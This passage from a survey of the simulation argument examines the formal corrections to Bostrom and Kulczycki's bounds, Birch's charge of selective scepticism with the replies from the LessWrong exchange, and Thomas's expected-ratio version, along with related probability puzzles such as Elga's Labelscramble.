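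*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, an unpublished draft by Wehr (2017), argues that the repairs had errors of their own. The draft grew out of an attempt to put both versions into formal logic.

The clearest error is a mismatch between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, Bostrom and Kulczycki say they will assume that the populations differ by no more than a factor of one million, so that H_n/H_s ≤ 1,000,000. In the appendix they assume H_n/H_s ≤ N/1,000,000. The two bounds are equal only if N is a trillion. If N is 9,900, the smallest value for which the proof works, the appendix's assumption requires non-simulating civilizations to have, on average, less than a hundredth of the population of simulating ones. That is a strong assumption, and the argument about 100 million years does not support it.

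Wehr calculates how large N must be under the main text's assumption. Suppose that (1) and (2) are both false by the 99 per cent standard. Then for each simulating civilization there can be up to 99 posthuman ones that fall short of N and up to 9,900 that never mature, for a total of 9,999 others. If each of these has a million times the population of the simulating civilization, N must be about 99 × 9,999 × 1,000,000, or 0.99 trillion, for Sims to outnumber everyone else by 99 to 1. Wehr also proves that no smaller bound would do, by constructing a universe with exactly these proportions in which all three propositions are false.

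The lower bound on N depends heavily on d, the largest permitted value of H_n/H_s. N must exceed 989,901 × d + 99. The table gives the result for three values of d, along with the lower bounds that follow from Wehr's general formula when all three propositions use 90 per cent instead of 99 per cent.

| Largest permitted H_n/H_s | N must exceed (99% standard) | N must exceed (90% standard) |
|---|---|---|
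| 1 | 990,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 | about 990 million | about 891,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 990 billion | about 891 million |

Computing power is no obstacle even in the worst of these cases. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* estimates that a planet-sized computer at full power could run a million ancestor simulations per second, or a trillion in about 12 days. Bostrom and Kulczycki add that a mature civilization might last for many millions of years and settle many millions of planets.

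The difficulty is with proposition (2), because "almost no posthuman civilizations run a trillion ancestor simulations" is much easier to satisfy than "almost none run many". Suppose that half of all civilizations become posthuman, that each of these runs a billion simulations, and that all populations are equal. Sims then outnumber everyone else by 500 million to one, but (2) is still true because no civilization reaches the threshold of a trillion. Someone who accepted this form of the trilemma and believed (2) could therefore draw no conclusion about whether they were a Sim.

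Wehr therefore thinks that the argument gets much of its force from vague words. The assumption about population looks very weak because it excludes only an "astronomically large" difference, and (2) looks like a bold claim because it concerns a "significant number" of simulations. But by the 99 per cent standard, the significant number must be nearly a million times the astronomically large one. This criticism seems right. Bostrom and Kulczycki remark that they could weaken their assumption by many more orders of magnitude, but this does not help, since each tenfold increase in the permitted difference also increases N tenfold. The criticism is not fatal, however, because someone who thinks that the two kinds of civilization have roughly equal populations needs a threshold of only about a million.

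The second repair comes close to giving that result without any assumption about total populations, since each history contains at most one person of a given birth rank. Wehr still finds two faults in it. One concerns condition (i), which requires E-observers in a substantial fraction of the histories that lead to many simulations. Wehr says that this fraction must be substantial relative to the corresponding fraction among other histories. That requirement is more exact, but calling the original an error seems too harsh, because the original already limits the ratio between the two fractions. If at least half of the simulating histories contain an E-observer, the fraction among the others can be at most twice as high, since no fraction exceeds 1. In the birth-rank example, virtually every simulating history contains such a person, so the fraction among the others can be only slightly higher.

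The other fault concerns what goes into E. Wehr argues that E must include everything we know that bears on whether our civilization will die out or run few simulations, not only what bears directly on whether we are Sims. The two questions are connected because if a civilization runs N simulations of its history, there are N Sims for each original person. Besides birth rank, Wehr would include the fact that one lives in a civilization confined to a single planet, where several nations have enough thermonuclear weapons to destroy the world. If such civilizations usually destroy themselves, people in our position are less likely to be Sims than birth rank alone suggests.

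This is a fair addition, but the evidence would have to be very strong to make much difference. If our predicament is ten times as common among histories that do not lead to many simulations as among those that do, the threshold rises from 990,000 to about 9.9 million, which the planet-sized computer could reach in ten seconds. To overturn the argument, we would need reason to think that civilizations in our predicament almost never run large numbers of simulations, which would amount to accepting (1) or (2) for civilizations like ours.

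Wehr prefers to state the population assumption openly, as a fourth alternative. In the simplest version, at least one of the following is true:

1. At least 99 per cent of civilizations as advanced as ours never become posthuman.
2. At least half of posthuman civilizations run fewer than 200 ancestor simulations.
3. We are more likely than not to be Sims.
4. People in our position are more common, on average, in civilizations that run fewer than 200 simulations than in those that run at least 200.

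The threshold falls to 200 mainly because (3) now requires only that more than half of the people in our position are Sims, and because (2) concerns half of posthuman civilizations rather than 99 per cent.

Even so, Wehr suspects that (2) is true. Wealthy posthumans would have too little to gain from programming something so complex, and most people in a civilization that had survived so long would find it abhorrent to recreate a history full of torture. Wehr also argues that a realistic simulation is demanding mainly because of the intelligent work needed to specify and maintain it, and much less because of the energy it uses. If so, that is a reason to expect many civilizations to run no simulations, but a poor reason to expect those that run one to stop before 200, because they can reuse the design with little extra effort. The moral objection avoids this problem because it applies to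 every run.

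## Can evidence gathered inside a simulation support the argument? From Birch to Thomas

The 2011 repairs correct the step from the number of simulations to the fraction of Sims. They still depend on Bostrom's estimates of computing power, which rest on measurements people made in our world. If our world is a simulation, the computers running it may obey different physical laws, and we may learn nothing about those computers from our measurements. Birch developed this worry into an argument that Bostrom relies on conflicting assumptions about evidence.

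### Birch's three claims

Birch formulates three claims that cannot all be true:

- *Good Evidence*: scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- *Impoverished Evidence*: my evidence supports no empirical claim that bears on whether I am a Sim, such as the claim that I have two physically real human hands.
- *Parity of Evidence*: my access to the facts about my own body is at least as good as my access to the facts about the limits of computation.

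If I have good evidence about the limits of computation, then by Parity I have evidence at least as good that I have hands. Impoverished Evidence denies this, so Good Evidence, Parity and Impoverished Evidence cannot all be true. Bostrom needs Good Evidence to show that mature civilizations could run enormous numbers of simulations. He needs Impoverished Evidence because the bland indifference principle applies only when I lack better evidence about my own case. Statistics about how common a junk DNA sequence is, for example, should not settle my credence that I have it once I have been tested. So Bostrom must reject Parity, which means trusting physics while doubting that he has hands, a combination Birch calls selective scepticism.

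The simplest way out would be to drop Impoverished Evidence, which Birch thinks is false. The trilemma would still hold, but it would no longer constrain anyone's credence in SIM. A person could believe that almost everyone is a Sim and still be confident, on the evidence of her senses, that she is human. This is close to Weatherson's position.

### The retreat to four alternatives

Bostrom could instead give up Good Evidence and keep a conditional version of it. Either I am a Sim, or I live at ground level, where my evidence about computing is accurate and the trilemma follows. So at least one of SIM, (1), (2) and (3) is true. Birch notes that Bostrom had already made a similar argument in 2008.

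Birch has two preliminary complaints about this move, neither of which seems serious. The first is that Bostrom would have to exclude other sceptical possibilities, such as my being a brain in a vat, without also excluding SIM. But one can list "I am deceived in some other way" as a fifth alternative, to which most people will give very little credence. The second is that the argument was supposed to start from science, whereas the new version starts from scepticism. But one need not be a sceptic to believe that *if* I am not a Sim, physics is roughly right.

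Birch's main objection is that the four-way version no longer constrains credence. If my credence in "(1) or (2)" is 0.7, it follows only that I should have a credence of at least 0.3 in the conditional "if I am not a Sim, then (3) is true". To get from there to SIM, Birch says, Bostrom needs a new principle:

Cr(SIM | if I am not a Sim, f_sim = x) ≥ x

Birch tests it on a variant of the DNA case. I hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but I also learn that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If I have no prior reason to think I am a non-carrier, I have no reason to trust the figure. If I do have such a reason, I have evidence about my own case and should not use an indifference principle. Either way, Birch sees no reason why my credence that I am a carrier should be at least 0.6.

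However, the new principle follows from the old one. Let A be the claim that f_sim = x. The conditional "if I am not a Sim, then A" is true in exactly the cases where "SIM or A" is true, so

Cr(SIM | SIM or A) = Cr(SIM) / [Cr(SIM) + Cr(A and not SIM)]

≥ Cr(SIM and A) / [Cr(SIM and A) + Cr(A and not SIM)] = Cr(SIM | A) = x

The inequality holds because Cr(SIM) is at least as large as Cr(SIM and A), and a/(a + b) rises with a. Informally, "SIM or A" covers every case that A covers, and I am a Sim in all the extra cases, so they cannot lower the probability of SIM. The last step applies the bland indifference principle.

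The constraint on credence therefore still holds. Suppose (3) means at least 99 per cent of people are Sims. By the indifference principle, my credence that (3) is true and I am human can be at most 0.01. If I am certain of the four-way disjunction and give 0.7 to "(1) or (2)", I must give at least 0.29 to SIM.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A commenter called Benja gave an equivalent proof on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *[Paper] On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*. Birch replied, conceding that the proof was valid and exposed an error in the paper. He then tried to reformulate the principle by adding a proposition V, that my evidence about f_sim is accurate. On the new version, I should condition on the claim that either f_sim = x and V is true, or f_sim ≠ x and V is false. Birch argued that V is much more likely if I am human, so learning that f_sim = x and that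 my evidence is accurate might well leave my credence in SIM below x.

Benja replied that no rewording could help, because Birch himself proves that the original principle and the four-way disjunction together yield Bostrom's constraint. The reformulated principle is also stronger than Bostrom needed. If my evidence indicates that f_sim = x, then it is accurate exactly when f_sim = x, so one of Birch's two alternatives must hold. Since I already know this, conditioning on it changes nothing, and the principle reduces to the claim that my credence in SIM should be at least x.

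Benja also argued that Cr already takes account of everything I know. If what I observe about computing makes it more likely that I am human, the indifference principle itself gives the wrong answer, and Birch should be attacking that principle.

A numerical example shows why Birch's DNA case seemed persuasive. Suppose I think 60 per cent and 20 per cent are equally likely to be the share of people who carry the sequence. My credences are then 0.3 that the share is 60 per cent and I am a carrier, 0.2 that it is 60 per cent and I am not, 0.1 that it is 20 per cent and I am a carrier, and 0.4 that it is 20 per cent and I am not. If I learn only that *if* I am a non-carrier the share is 60 per cent, I exclude the last case. My credence that I am a carrier becomes 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, which is above 0.6 as the proof requires.

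Suppose instead that someone tells me "60 per cent", and that non-carriers always hear the true figure while carriers hear a random whole number from 1 to 100. A non-carrier would certainly hear "60" if that were the true figure, which contributes 0.2. A carrier would hear it one time in a hundred, which contributes 0.4/100, or 0.004. My credence that I am a carrier should fall to about 2 per cent. Birch's intuition is right here, but only because hearing "60" is strong evidence that I am not a carrier. The original DNA principle also fails in this case.

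The rest of the objection therefore depends on whether Sims would be about as likely as humans to find evidence that powerful computers are possible. They would not be if simulators invented the physics of each simulation at random. But a faithful ancestor simulation would reproduce early discoveries about computing, just as it would reproduce stubbed toes. These are the simulations that Bostrom counts in (3), so the indifference principle looks safest in the cases his argument relies on.

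### Trusting physics while doubting one's hands

Birch also considers three ways to reject Parity directly. One is to argue that the limits of computation are the same whatever a computer is made of, so a Sim can discover them as well as anyone. Birch replies that these limits depend on the available materials and the laws of physics, both of which might be different outside the simulation.

The same point bears on a recent argument against the simulation hypothesis. In 2025, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza used the physics of information and energy to argue that a universe like ours could not simulate a similar universe. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post whose writers also published a journal response, objects that this does not affect Bostrom's basic premise, because our physics does not limit simulators whose physics is different. Even if theirs is the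 same, an ancestor simulation needs to reproduce people's experiences, not a whole universe.

Another defence is that simulated computers set a lower bound on the power of the real ones. Birch answers that the simulated computers may be faked, so a Sim can safely infer only that at least one civilization was able to run at least one simulation.

The third defence draws on Adam Elga's work on duplicates. Suppose a brain in a vat somewhere has experiences that exactly match mine. I may not know which of the two I am, but we live in the same world and have the same beliefs about it, so my doubt about who I am need not make me doubt my beliefs about physics. Birch accepts this, but only for exact duplicates. If I knew that bananas looked a different colour to the brain in the vat, I would have to doubt my beliefs about the colour of bananas. Simulations of broadly human lives are unlikely to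 contain an exact copy of me. Bostrom would therefore need a weaker assumption, that real and simulated experience are equally reliable about the limits of computation, and Birch sees no reason to believe it. There would be a reason if the simulations were faithful ancestor simulations, but a Sim cannot assume that she is in one of those.

Recent writing on the subject distinguishes two types of simulation argument, which makes selective scepticism look less arbitrary. In the first type, I take an ordinary picture of the world as given and argue that I cannot tell where I am in it. Imagine a woman with a chipped blue cup on her desk. She expects her descendants to run a thousand simulations of her century, but she also expects all record of the cup to be lost, so that no Sim will have one like it. She can tell where she is in this picture because she is the only person in it with that cup.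 An argument of the first type therefore fails against her, and it would fail against almost anyone.

In an argument of the second type, she compares different worlds. Before she looked at her desk, she had no reason to expect the cup to be at ground level rather than in any particular one of the thousand simulations. So for each world in which the cup is at ground level, there are a thousand equally likely worlds in which it is in a simulation. After seeing the cup, she should still think it a thousand times more likely that she is a Sim than that she is a human whose descendants run a thousand simulations. She reaches this conclusion by refusing to favour one of 1,001 similar hypotheses, not by trusting her physics and arbitrarily doubting her desk.

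This version depends on judgements about which worlds are equally likely before we have any evidence. These judgements seem reasonable when the worlds differ only in where a cup is. They are less clear if our descendants plan to simulate only intelligent squid, because we would then have to compare that world with one in which some other species simulates humans who plan to simulate squid.

Indifference can also give inconsistent results. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, the chance that a side is under half a metre is one half if we are indifferent about length, but one eighth if we are indifferent about volume. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) uses problems like this, which go back to Bertrand's paradox, to argue that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling.

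### The charge of instability

Crawford (2013) raises two objections in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*. The first is that a parallel argument would show that I am a freak observer, a conscious being formed by chance in a quantum or thermodynamic fluctuation, and I cannot be both a freak observer and a Sim. The second, more fundamental objection is that evidence for the existence of Sims or freak observers gives me no reason to think that I am one.

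Thomas also attributes the charge of "epistemic instability" to Crawford. If I trust my evidence about computing, I conclude that I am probably a Sim. But a Sim has little reason to trust that evidence, so I lose my reason for the conclusion. I then go back to thinking I am human, trust the evidence again, and the cycle repeats.

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the corresponding worry about freak observers (Boltzmann brains) is an illusion. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle you believe contains aspirin. You then read the label, which describes Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. The label seems to show that you took Labelscramble, but if you did, you can't trust the label.

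You can resolve this by asking how likely you were to have this experience on each hypothesis. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only a hallucinogen could make you misread it. Then you could have seen those words only if you had taken Labelscramble, so you should conclude that you took it. Suppose instead that the bottle might be mislabelled, and that the drug makes people see random strings of 100 characters. The drug would then almost never produce a readable description, so you almost certainly did not take it, and the bottle is probably mislabelled. Both conclusions are stable. What you seem to see can be evidence that your eyesight is unreliable and still happen to be correct.

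The same method works for simulations. My evidence about computing is good if I am human, and it may be bad only if I am a Sim, in which case the simulation hypothesis is true anyway. I can compare how well each hypothesis predicts my experience without first deciding whether to trust that experience. The comparison also weakens the parallel with freak observers. Random fluctuations would mostly produce incoherent experience, like the 100-character strings, whereas an ancestor simulation would produce a world that looked orderly.

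### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas's argument that I am probably a Sim does not rely on high ratio. He replaces it with *high expectation*, the premise that, assuming I am not a Sim, the expected ratio of Sims to non-simulated people in a suitable reference class is high. He provisionally takes the class to be people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth.

Suppose that, *if I am human*, there is a 90 per cent chance that the class contains no Sims and a 10 per cent chance that it contains 100 Sims for every human. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now compare three possibilities:

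- There are no Sims and I am human. Give this a weight of 9.
- There are 100 Sims per human and I am human. This has a weight of 1, because it is a ninth as likely as the first.
- There are 100 Sims per human and I am a Sim. This has a weight of 100, because if all I know is that I belong to a class with 100 Sims per human, the odds that I am a Sim are 100 to 1.

The odds that I am a Sim are therefore at least 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though simulations would be unlikely if I were human. The odds could be higher because the list may leave out other ways of being a Sim.

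The general proof has the same structure. Thomas calls the rule behind the third weight *calibration*: given only that I am in the class and that the ratio is r, the odds that I am a Sim are r. For people in the class it follows that

Cr(SIM) ≥ Σ Cr(SIM and ratio = r) = Σ r × Cr(human and ratio = r)

The last sum is Cr(human) multiplied by the expected ratio given that I am human. Dividing by Cr(human) shows that the odds that I am a Sim are at least that expected ratio.

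This answers the charge that the argument undermines itself. If I am human, my evidence about computers and civilization is evidence about ground level, and I can use it to estimate the expected ratio. Concluding that I am probably a Sim does not undermine the estimate, because the estimate only covers what is true if I am human.

Thomas says that Brueckner's inscrutability charge does not affect this argument either. He is mostly right, because the argument needs only a lower limit on one probability. If I am human and the chance of a trillion Sims per human is at least one in a million, the expected ratio of Sims to humans is at least a million to one. Someone who thinks we cannot justify even a lower limit could still resist the argument.

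A more serious objection concerns the 10 per cent. Suppose I start with an *overall* credence of 10 per cent that there are 100 Sims per human, and I accept calibration. I must divide this 0.1 in the ratio of 100 to 1, giving about 0.099 to being a Sim and 0.001 to being human. The odds that I am a Sim are then 0.099 to 0.901, or about 1 to 9. If I assume that I am human, the chance of the 100 Sims drops from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, so high expectation is false. In Thomas's example, by contrast, my overall credence in the world with Sims is 101/110, or about 92 per cent.

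Both sets of credences satisfy calibration. The disagreement is over whether ordinary forecasts about simulations give the chance *given that I am human* or the chance overall. Thomas needs the first reading, which has uncomfortable results. On that reading, if experts put the chance of a trillion Sims per human at one in a billion, the expected ratio would still be 1,000, and I should be nearly certain that I am a Sim. A person who accepts calibration can reasonably respond by thinking it even less likely that she is a human in a world full of Sims.

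### The reference class and the empty universe

Thomas's argument also requires the reference class to be *admissible*. Once I know that I belong to it, the rest of my evidence must make little difference to the odds that I am a Sim, or to the expected ratio if I am human. This requirement is hard to combine with high expectation. A class defined by everything I know about myself is guaranteed to be admissible, but hardly any Sims will belong to it. If the class instead includes most people who have ever lived, it may contain many Sims, but I will have other evidence that could matter. Thomas points out that the classic argument faces the same difficulty.

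He finds the apparent emptiness of the universe the most interesting example. We ordinarily say that we know our world is more than ten billion years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. Simulators would save effort by simulating a small inhabited region and making the rest merely look vast and empty. If the reference class includes only people whose world really is vast and mostly lifeless, it will contain few Sims. If the class is not restricted in this way, I seem to have further evidence that I am human.

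Thomas suggests three replies. First, on an internalist view of evidence, my evidence is only that the world *appears* vast and lifeless, which is equally true for many Sims. Second, an externalist could say that I can't know the world really is so empty, because the odds of being a Sim are high given how things appear. This adapts Bostrom's reply to Weatherson about ubiquitous illusions. Third, one could concede that a human's evidence strongly supports being human, but hold that a fallible person may still be reasonable in not being confident of that. Thomas presents the replies tentatively and admits that he has no compelling argument for the second.

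### Finding a laboratory full of simulations

Bostrom and Preston Greene both say that if we discovered a laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds, we should become more confident that we are Sims. Thomas argues that the discovery could instead be evidence that we are not Sims, and credits the reason to Lewis's *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013), though Lewis thinks that the simulation argument itself succeeds.

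Suppose people at ground level run 100 simulated worlds, people in each of those worlds run 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain simulations. If all the worlds have equal populations, the odds that I am a Sim start at 10,100 to 1. Once I learn that my own world contains simulations, they fall to 100 to 1. I should still think I am a Sim, but the discovery has made it less likely.

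Harris reaches a similar result from the risk of overloading computers at lower levels, a risk that does not exist at ground level. Successfully running a simulation is therefore evidence that we are not in a simulation whose makers or resources prevent further simulations, but it fits well with our being in one that allows them.

Perhaps, though, I learn only that the laboratory *appears* to be running simulations, since I cannot see what is happening inside the computers. This would strongly support SIM only if Sims were much more likely than humans to come across such a laboratory, and Thomas sees no reason to think they are. Crawford points out that I would also be unlikely to live in one of the simulations on the laboratory's computers. This might change if the computers contained exact duplicates of me, because I would then have to ask which of them I was.
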